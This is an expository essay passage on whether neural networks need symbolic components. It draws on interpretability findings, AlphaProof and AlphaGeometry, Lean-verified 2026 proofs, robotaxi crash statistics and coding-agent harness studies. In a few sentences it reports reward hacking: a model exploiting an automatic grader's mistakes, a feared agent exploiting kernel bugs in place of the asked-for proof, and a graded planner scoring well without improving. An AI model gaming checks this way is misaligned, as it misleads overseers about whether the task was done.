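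Li and Webb (2026) investigated where such roles come from in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained small networks on the ABA and ABB task and measured how often swapping the role inside the network changed its answer to the one the other rule would give. With two rules and a vocabulary of 100 words, the network reached 95% accuracy but the swap worked only 5% of the time, so the network was using some other method. With 500 words or more, the swap nearly always worked. With 100 words but ten rules, it worked 95% of the time.

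The other method was a statistical shortcut. In one version, some words appeared only as A during training and others only as B. Networks with small vocabularies learned these associations and failed when the researchers reversed them, while networks with large vocabularies handled the reversal. The design of the network mattered far less than the data. Even a plain network without attention (the transformer's mechanism for relating words to one another) learned the roles, though it took about twice as many training steps.

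In terms of Marcus's formula, varied experience (e) replaced built-in representation (r), but the networks needed a great deal of it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, this substitution worked every time only after training on 100,000 different examples, although a programmer could write the rule in one line. The small networks also reproduced only the first of Llama's three stages and applied the rule differently.

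### Sums without column arithmetic

Addition is an obvious place to look for a learned algorithm, but the evidence there points against one. Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel processes. One estimates that the total is near 92. The other uses the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

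When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition from texts written by people, but had learned to do addition separately. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence that it runs the algorithm it describes.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) calls the arithmetic of language models a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules that each favour certain answers. One neuron it lists, for example, promotes answers such as 5 and 005. Column addition works on numbers of any length because it repeats the same step, but rules based on estimates and memorised endings are not guaranteed to do so.

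The model can still reuse these pieces where no sum is written out, much as a programmer reuses a subroutine. The feature for "6 plus 9" also becomes active when Claude 3.5 Haiku has to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the sum is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998.

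### Learned operations and reliable ones

Most of these findings come from cases the researchers selected. Jenner and colleagues filtered their puzzles for difficulty, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Such cases can show that a network has learned an operation, but not how often the network depends on it.

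These findings refute the claim that a neural network can only match surface patterns. They also support Browning and LeCun's prediction for a few operations, although Marcus can still call such networks learned hybrids.

For an engineer, a mechanism's reliability matters more than whether it is called symbolic. No one has shown that any of these networks contains a general symbolic engine, one that would apply any given rule to any symbols and always act on the result. The closest candidates are Llama's representations of roles, which aren't fully independent of the words that fill them, and Leela's look-ahead, which other parts of the network can override even when it has found checkmate.

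## Mathematics from AlphaProof to the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, hybrid systems and pure language models have worked on the same problems, which makes them easier to compare than in most fields. The usual test is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for people under 20. Contestants get six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each, and each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum score of 42. They must write proofs, so a lucky guess earns very little.

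### A network draws and an engine deduces

Many geometry problems become easy once someone draws the right extra line. Suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. A line from A to the midpoint D of BC splits the triangle into two halves with three matching sides, so the halves are copies of each other and the angles match. The rest of the proof follows mechanically from known rules once AD is drawn, but those rules don't specify which of countless possible lines to draw.

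*Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which divides the work between a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine deduces everything it can from the diagram. If the goal isn't among the results, the language model, which has 151 million weights, proposes another point or line, and the engine runs again.

The engine also produced the training data. The researchers generated random diagrams, let the engine deduce facts from each one, and traced every fact back to the parts of the diagram that its proof needed. Some proofs needed a point that the fact itself didn't mention, as the proof above needs D, and these points became the network's examples of useful constructions. This process produced 100 million proofs, about 9 million of which contained such a point.

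They tested AlphaGeometry on 30 past Olympiad problems, of which an average gold medallist would solve about 26.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing the whole proof | 0 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s | 10 |
| The symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| The engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The network therefore added 11 problems to what the engine could solve alone. Geometry suits symbolic methods unusually well, and Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) later showed that the comparison had understated what older methods could do. In their tests, Wu's method solved 15 of the problems, and combining it with standard deduction solved 21 on a laptop without a neural network.

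AlphaGeometry needed no human proofs, but it trained on a very large number of examples, 100 million. When trained on a fifth of them, it still solved 21 problems. The symbolic engine made examples easy to produce, which is a different benefit from needing few of them.

### Proof as a game against Lean

Most Olympiad problems are not about geometry, and for these DeepMind used Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Freer and Subramanian's lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe the kernel as trusted and the proofs it checks as untrusted. The design therefore works equally well whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote the proof.

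AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described in Nature in 2025, treats proving as a game. A position is a list of statements still to prove, and a move is a command to Lean. Suppose the goal is to show that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The command for induction replaces this goal with two smaller ones. The first is the case n = 0, where there is nothing to add and the sum is 0. The second is that if the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives (n + 1)². Much as in AlphaZero, a network suggests moves and estimates how promising each position is, a tree search uses these suggestions and estimates to look for a proof, and successful proofs become training data. The search differs from one for Go because a command can split a goal in two, and AlphaProof must then prove both.

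To get enough practice problems, the team had a language model translate about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate but still usable as exercises, because Lean can check proofs of them too.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Their combined score of 28 was one point short of gold. People had first translated the problems into Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 took 19 seconds, but AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, far longer than the exam allows. It spent much of that time training further on many variants of the problem it was trying to solve.

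### The same contest in ordinary language

A year later, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, a gold-level result. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the exam's time limit. According to The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols, reasoning*, they used no symbolic tools while solving the problems, though tools such as verifiers may have been used in training.

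Systems that did use Lean also entered in 2025. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the language, lists a gold-level result for Harmonic's Aristotle and a silver for ByteDance's Seed Prover.

| Year | System | Lean while solving? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | Yes, except for geometry | Silver, 28 points |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | No | Gold, 35 points |
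| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | No | Gold, 35 points |
| 2025 | Aristotle | Yes | Gold |
| 2025 | Seed Prover | Yes | Silver |

The 2025 results refute the claim that a network needs a symbolic engine to reason at this level. They don't show that giving up Lean caused the improvement, because the 2025 language models were also a year newer and much larger than AlphaProof's network, which had about 3 billion weights. Aristotle, which used Lean, also did well.

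Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, thinks advocates of hybrids have the roles backwards when they treat the exact symbolic solver as the real intelligence and the network as its assistant. The Decoder quotes him describing mathematical symbols and formal languages such as Lean as "tools we learn how to use", and he thinks people make progress through the ideas behind the symbols. On this view, a model that learns to write Lean is like a student who learns algebra. Marcus could still call such a model a hybrid whenever it runs Lean.

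AI systems reportedly achieved perfect scores in 2026, but these are hard to count as evidence for either approach. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced scores of 42 points, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. It describes both entrants as AI models and doesn't mention proof checkers. Deedy Das, an investor, also gave the problems to four other systems and reported full marks for all of them. Three came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and the fourth came from Axiom Math, which has relied on Lean for earlier results. If Das's marking was right, the contest can no longer separate the approaches.

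### Rewards that a program can check

A network that works without a symbolic tool may still owe its skill to one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the best-known account of how this works in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers gave a language model problems with known answers and had it write several attempts at each. A short program then compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code on test cases. Correct attempts earned a reward, and training made the text of those attempts more probable. The researchers used each reward's distance from the group's average:

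A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so the model shifts towards what the four right attempts had in common. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, A is zero and the model learns nothing, so the training problems have to be ones it solves only some of the time.

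One version of the model, R1-Zero, had no worked solutions to imitate at this stage. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from about 16% to above 70%, and its chains of thought grew longer without any instruction to do so.

The program that compares answers is a tiny symbolic component, and the finished model works without it. The program also checks much less than Lean does. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method, and a reward based only on the answer would encourage the pupil to use that method again.

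DeepSeek's researchers also tried and abandoned two methods that were more elaborate. One used a second network to grade each step of the reasoning. The researchers found it hard to define a step in ordinary text and to judge whether it was right. Human graders were too slow, and the model learned to exploit the mistakes of an automatic grader.

The other was tree search in the style of AlphaGo. A chess position typically has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.5 million sequences of four moves. A language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens at each step, which gives 10^20 sequences of four tokens, although most are nonsense. The researchers limited how far each branch could spread, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. It also needed a network to score unfinished reasoning, and they couldn't train one accurate enough for the model to keep improving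 from its own searches.

AlphaProof's search worked, probably because each step in Lean is a complete command, an illegal step fails at once, and Lean lists exactly what is left to prove after a legal one. DeepSeek's search through ordinary text lacked these features, so its failure is evidence about searching through text, not about tree search in general.

Comparing final answers doesn't work for Olympiad proofs, because the problem often states what the contestant has to prove. Lean can check proofs instead, but *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) later did without it, using a language model trained to grade whole proofs in ordinary language. The grader's training started from marks given by experts, and a further check tested whether its criticisms were justified. The resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. So a learned grader can be good enough for contest proofs, even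 though the earlier attempt to grade single steps had failed.

### Three famous problems in 2026

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved a problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. It asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles with a shared side. Erdős conjectured that for large n the number grows hardly faster than n, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than his conjecture allows. The newsletter Understanding AI calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. A Lean version of 1.2 million lines, written with human help, followed in July, so confidence in the result at first depended on expert readers.

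Lean had a bigger role in September, when OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations for fluid flow, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote its results out fully in Lean. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted related results from work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster had Lean proofs for the three results he released and held back a fourth because its verification had not finished. The post adds that mathematicians now use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they have written an explanation that anyone can follow.

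Then, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. Zeta is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. Alpöge also proved the corresponding statement for a wider family of functions.

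He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional proof. The Lean community and that of Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, certified the result the next day. For comparison, Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes how a proof about the densest way to stack spheres was checked after Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced it in 1998. Twelve referees spent four years on it and declared themselves 99% certain. Hales then started a project to check the proof by machine, which took from 2003 to 2014.

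A more direct comparison is under way. Hours after Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a separate proof of the hypothesis without AI. Mathematicians are still reading the draft, which is about 940 pages long. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo considers it far from ready.

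### Proving the right theorem

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of a file. It can't confirm that this statement is the famous problem, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone might write Fermat's last theorem as follows:

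for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it would pass. It would be worse if a typing error added the condition n < 3. No number would satisfy both conditions, so the statement would be true only because it applied to no cases, and a one-line proof would pass.

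Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any proof of this kind. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answers all four for Alpöge's proof.

**Is the statement correct?** Loeffler and Stoll, not Alpöge, added the formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib well before there was a proof, as part of a larger project they report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. It states that for every complex number s, if zeta(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because zeta has no value there, but Lean requires every function to return a value for every input.

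Dozens of people compiled the proof's Lean library and got the same exported file. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that 175,187 modules compiled without errors. Sutherland ran his checks with Anthropic's own Claude Code, which would be a concern if his were the only checks.

A theorem with the right name could still prove the wrong statement, because "zeta" could be redefined somewhere in the 17 million lines of code. To rule this out, the checkers wrote a small second file, the challenge, which imports only Mathlib and contains the intended statement with a gap in place of the proof. Two independent tools found that Alpöge's theorem matched the challenge. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. The theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge's proof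 has no extra assumptions or gaps.

A proof assistant's kernel checks whether a proof is valid, but kernels can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people began to worry that AI agents would exploit one instead of writing the proof they were asked for. He had not seen an agent try this without being told to. His answer was a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. It accepted the Riemann proof in a little over three minutes. Lean's official kernel and several checkers written by other people in different programming languages also accepted it. All of them checked an exported file that could not run any code hidden in the original.

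Other results from 2026 have not passed all of these tests. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a careless reader could assume that any result released with Lean code had been proved in Lean.

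The statement of a theorem can also be hard to check. Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because it fits on one line and people had already written and vetted the definitions it uses.

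Even a correct formal proof can establish less than was announced. OpenAI said in October that it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, argues that the Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description excludes unless it has further properties. Lean can't settle this dispute, because both sides can accept the proof and still disagree about the significance of what it proves.

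### Discovery and assurance

A person, a network and a symbolic checker made quite different contributions to the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge says he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a related result in an easier setting. Stepanov relied on a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. In a note quoted by Mint (2026), Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

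A person and a network discovered the proof, but the reason to believe it is that the checkers verified it. Alpöge couldn't vouch for all of it himself, and nobody would have trusted a language model to confirm that 17 million lines are correct. A referee should be strict and literal, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls Lean's checker "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless" and modern AI models "fuzzy and statistical".

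The two jobs sometimes overlap. People proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, so it was already certain when Claude began writing out its 13-million-line proof in Lean in August 2026. Anthropic's account of the project describes a shared graph of 29,511 theorems, where a proof was added to each theorem once the system had accepted that proof. Because a checker tested every proof, a mistake in one couldn't spread to the thousands that relied on it. Repairing errors this way stops them from compounding over a long task, so the checker contributed to capability as well as to trust.

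The 2026 proofs are strong evidence that a network can do the creative part of mathematics without an engineer building in the ideas. They are equally strong evidence for keeping a symbolic checker, because people can read a smaller share of a network's output as it produces more. Like AlphaProof's results, they are not evidence that hybrids learn from few examples.

A checker doesn't provide understanding either. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. Mathematicians want to know why the hypothesis is true, partly because the reasons may help them solve other problems. According to Understanding AI, it is too early to tell whether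 the new proof contains ideas that would help in this way.

### Where nobody can check the answer

It is unclear how far this success will spread. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research itself. Understanding AI takes seriously the opposite possibility, that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

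These two predictions are compatible because there is no definitive test of a wedding plan. A proof has an exact goal, and a program can check each attempt within minutes. A failed attempt uses only computing time, so Claude could fail at the same lemma a thousand times and carry on. A wedding planner has no formal statement of a good wedding, learns the result months later, and gets one attempt per couple. A language model could grade the plans, but the planner might then learn to score well without making better plans, as happened with DeepSeek's graders of single steps. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges the problem for writing tasks, where its researchers had no reliable reward and relied much more on human examples.

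Many useful tasks fall between these extremes. Tests can check a computer program, but only for the cases somebody thought to include. A laboratory can check within days whether a drug kills a bacterium in a dish, but finding out whether it helps patients takes years. In robotics or driving, engineers would first have to define exactly what counts as safe, which is much harder than stating the Riemann hypothesis.

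Skills learned on checkable problems may also carry over to problems that are harder to check. A model that has learned to notice its own mistakes in algebra might notice them in a legal argument too. The 2025 Olympiad models are mildly encouraging, since they wrote sound proofs in ordinary English with no checker to correct them. But an expert could still mark those proofs right or wrong.

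## Self-driving cars and coding agents in use

A driverless taxi's mistakes can injure people, and it encounters things that no test designer would think to include, such as geese sitting in the road. Records from daily use therefore cover more variety than any set of puzzles, but they are much less useful for explaining why a system does well. Two companies' cars may differ in their networks, sensors, maps and streets, and nobody runs a second fleet with only one of these changed. Coding agents are easier to study because researchers can replace the software around a language model while keeping the model the same.

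### How the cars work

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, once used many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for detecting green lights. It has since merged them into a few large ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the main parts. One network combines input from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Another, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, this network can prompt the car to turn around even if the lanes are clear. A third part uses the output of both networks to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path for the car.

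The system's parts exchange lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training, so the error signal can pass back through the whole system. This avoids the problem Browning and LeCun describe with rules that flip from "stop" to "go". The system also produces an explicit description of the scene, with objects, their attributes and the layout of the roads, which makes its plans easier to check. A separate layer then checks each proposed path.

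Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the cars use detailed maps as one more input, much like a memory of the street. It says the checking layer tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws. It also calls this layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the checker consists of explicit rules, and the checker may have little in common with Lean's proof-checking kernel.

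Tesla went further towards a single network. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, explained why in the talk *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). The network takes in video from seven or eight cameras and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. Thirty seconds of input can amount to about two billion tokens, which the network reduces to about two output tokens.

Tesla had previously used separate modules, which were easier to debug. Elluswamy says they failed partly because engineers could not write down what people want from a driver. His example is a puddle that the car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. A programmer can easily forbid entering that lane, but would struggle to specify how much risk the car should take to avoid the puddle. He also says that information is lost when the object-recognition module passes its results to the planning module.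 The single network can still output the objects and traffic lights it detects, or an explanation of a decision in words. Engineers use these outputs for debugging, but only the control commands drive the car.

Even this system uses more than pixels. Its inputs include a route, which ordinary route-planning software presumably supplies, and Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* also lists navigation maps as an input.

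The British company Wayve takes a similar approach. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, agrees with an interviewer who describes the system as sensor inputs, motion output and a "gigantic neural net in the middle". According to a 2026 funding announcement published by OTPP, a Canadian pension fund that invests in Wayve, the system has driven in more than 500 cities without tuning for any of them. That would be impressive out-of-distribution generalisation, but the number of cities doesn't measure how well the system drove there. When Wayve began offering rides through Uber in London, a licensed driver supervised from inside each car, according to IoT Insider, so there is no driverless record to compare with Waymo's.

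Waymo says it has tried pure end-to-end systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that they could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale, but he gave no figures. Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in high safety standards because it has done far more testing than its rivals.

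### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. The rates for all injury crashes, including those someone else caused, are 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers.

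The figure for human drivers comes from police reports. Waymo adjusted it upward because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion by its own method. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the institute found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

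This is good evidence that Waymo's combined system is safer than the average driver on city streets. The evidence doesn't extend to freeways, which the human benchmark excludes.

Suppose that roadworks close part of a freeway and a driverless car drives into the closed stretch. The rule "don't enter a closed road" is easy to write, but to apply it the car has to recognise that the cones and patrol cars ahead mean the road is closed. If the networks miss that, a checker with a perfect copy of the traffic laws can still approve the path, much as a hybrid with correct rules can go wrong when its network misreads the symbols. An outdated map or a faulty checker could cause the same mistake, so you couldn't tell from the mistake alone which part was at fault.

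### Tesla's crash record

Tesla's own safety report, summarised in Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*, has the best current figures for the company's driverless service. Between 22 January and 18 October 2026, the cars drove 3.1 million miles with no safety employee on board, and Tesla reports no injuries. It estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over that distance.

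Tesla's count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made first contact. It leaves out, for example, a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and an occupant of the SUV went to hospital. If the human estimate covers the same kind of collision, which is unclear, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 9.1 and zero.

We can't tell from this figure whether Tesla is as safe as Waymo. A fleet with Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would average about two in 3.1 million miles, and would have none about one time in eight. Tesla's true rate could therefore be lower than Waymo's, equal to it or somewhat higher.

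Critics use a different count from Tesla's. The newsletter Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found 24 driverless Tesla crashes in federal filings over nearly 2 million miles up to the end of September. One put someone in hospital, and may be the crash that Tesla's count leaves out. These numbers don't support the title's claim, because companies report many minor collisions that an ordinary driver would ignore. IIHS judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of the 736 self-driving crashes it examined. Regulators have since raised the reporting threshold, so this percentage may not apply to Tesla's crashes, but many of those were clearly minor too. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* puts the median speed before impact at 1 mph across the 43 reports on Tesla's robotaxi service, including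 those with a safety monitor in the car.

Speeding may be a more revealing problem than these crashes. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, the US road safety regulator is looking into reports that the cars exceeded speed limits near schools, though without hitting anyone. A network that learns from human drivers might well copy their speeding, and a limiter written in ordinary code would be an obvious remedy. The limiter would still need the correct limit, which near a school can depend on the time of day, so the car would need either an accurate map or a network that reads the signs correctly.

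### Why the two fleets are hard to compare

| | Waymo | Tesla's driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Maps | Detailed maps of each service area | Navigation maps |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | 3.1 million, through 18 October 2026 |
| Where | Mostly Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles | Mostly Austin and Dallas |
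| Injury crashes counted | All, whoever caused them | Only those in which the robotaxi hit first |
| Remote driving | None described in its crash reports | A remote operator was driving in three crashes since January 2026 |

The remote-driving row comes from Motorhead's reading of the filings. Remote drivers complicate the comparison because they caused some of Tesla's crashes but also took over where the network had stopped and could not continue.

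Mileage is uncertain too. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles in December 2026, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether that total included supervised driving. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies did not publish their driverless mileage.

Differences in sensors are probably the biggest obstacle to drawing conclusions about hybrids. Thirumalai says that the perception of Waymo's models was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. If Waymo's cars prove safer per mile than Tesla's, the reason may be lidar, which an end-to-end network can use as easily as a hybrid can.

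A fairer test would simulate the same kind of car, with the same sensors and on the same roads, with and without the checking layer. It would also help to know how often that layer rejects a path in normal service and how many of those paths would have ended in a crash, but neither of Waymo's accounts of its design gives these numbers.

### The rules inside Claude Code

The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked in 2026. Marcus pointed to a central file with 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and conditions nested 12 levels deep. He compared it to the classical symbolic AI of John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, and concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He made a similar argument in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, saying that AI companies were quietly adopting symbolic methods while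 still promoting scale in public.

The number of branches shows that the program is complicated, and Marcus himself calls the symbolic code "a mess". But it doesn't show what the branches are for, since a branch that chooses how to display an error message counts as much as one that rejects a bad edit.

The usual objection is that almost every AI product is a hybrid by this standard. A commenter who agreed with Marcus unintentionally supported this objection by recalling that simple text matching already screened GPT-3's output for forbidden content. Marcus can accept this, but then he can't explain why Claude Code is better than earlier products by calling it a hybrid, because they were hybrids too.

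His claim about the cause is more useful than the label because researchers can test it. If the rules make the agent perform well, replacing them should change how many tasks it completes.

### Changing the harness or the model

A harness is the ordinary software that gives a model its instructions and tools and manages its memory. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses, including Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and does not manage long conversations. The main tasks were to fix real bugs in open-source software, and automatic tests determined whether each fix worked.

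The study also reran the same model in the same harness, which earlier studies had seldom done. On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of these tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with the third harness, OpenCode. Claude Code, an elaborate program from the model's own developer, gave it no visible advantage. On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code was about two points ahead, which could have been chance. The small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved only 10 or 11 of the hard tasks in Claude Code. Both models had the same rules around them, so nearly all of that gap must come from the models.

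In separate tests, Liu and Han also removed the file-editing tools, removed the command line, and used a version of Claude Code from a year earlier. Each time, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved differed from its usual number by at most one. A capable model can apparently work without either the editing tools or the command line, as long as it has the other.

Several other studies point the same way.

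| Study | Different harness, same model | Different model, same harness |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, 45 hard tasks | 13% of outcomes change | 26% of outcomes change |
| Agents' Last Exam, cited by Liu and Han | 4.9 points between the best and worst of 5 | 16.8 points between the best and worst of 12 |
| Vats and Golev, 50 tasks | 0 to 8 points | 4 to 10 points |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 642 tasks | 0.3% of the variation in outcomes | 2.7% of the variation in outcomes |

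*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) used only two models, and most of the differences it found between harnesses could be due to chance. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes a further 32% of the variation to the task, since some faults are much harder to fix than others. The share due to the model also depends on which models are tested. It would look small with three models of similar strength, but adding a much weaker one would make it look large.

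Coding-agent harnesses differ more in token use. Vats and Golev found that one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Liu and Han found much smaller differences, which they attributed partly to the instructions a harness sends to the model at every step. These instructions total 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

The harness sometimes matters a great deal. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of text at a time, which a long programming session soon fills. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with a harness that kept the full conversation, and 72 with one that mechanically shortened old tool results and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. Memory settings also made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, so ordinary code seems to help most when a model would otherwise lose track of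 its own work.

A harness can also work well with one model and poorly with another. With one Qwen model, OpenCode's success rate on the easier tasks was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than that of the other harnesses, probably because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a long response was cut off. On the hard tasks, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model.

These results count against Marcus's explanation of Claude Code's success, but they don't support deep learning alone. Every harness in these studies, even the simplest, runs a loop in ordinary code and passes the model's commands to ordinary programs. No comparison included a model without such software. A model without it could describe a repair but couldn't change a file. The results also don't show that scaling is why some models did better. Training may have improved them in other ways, such as through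 rewards from programs that run tests on their code.

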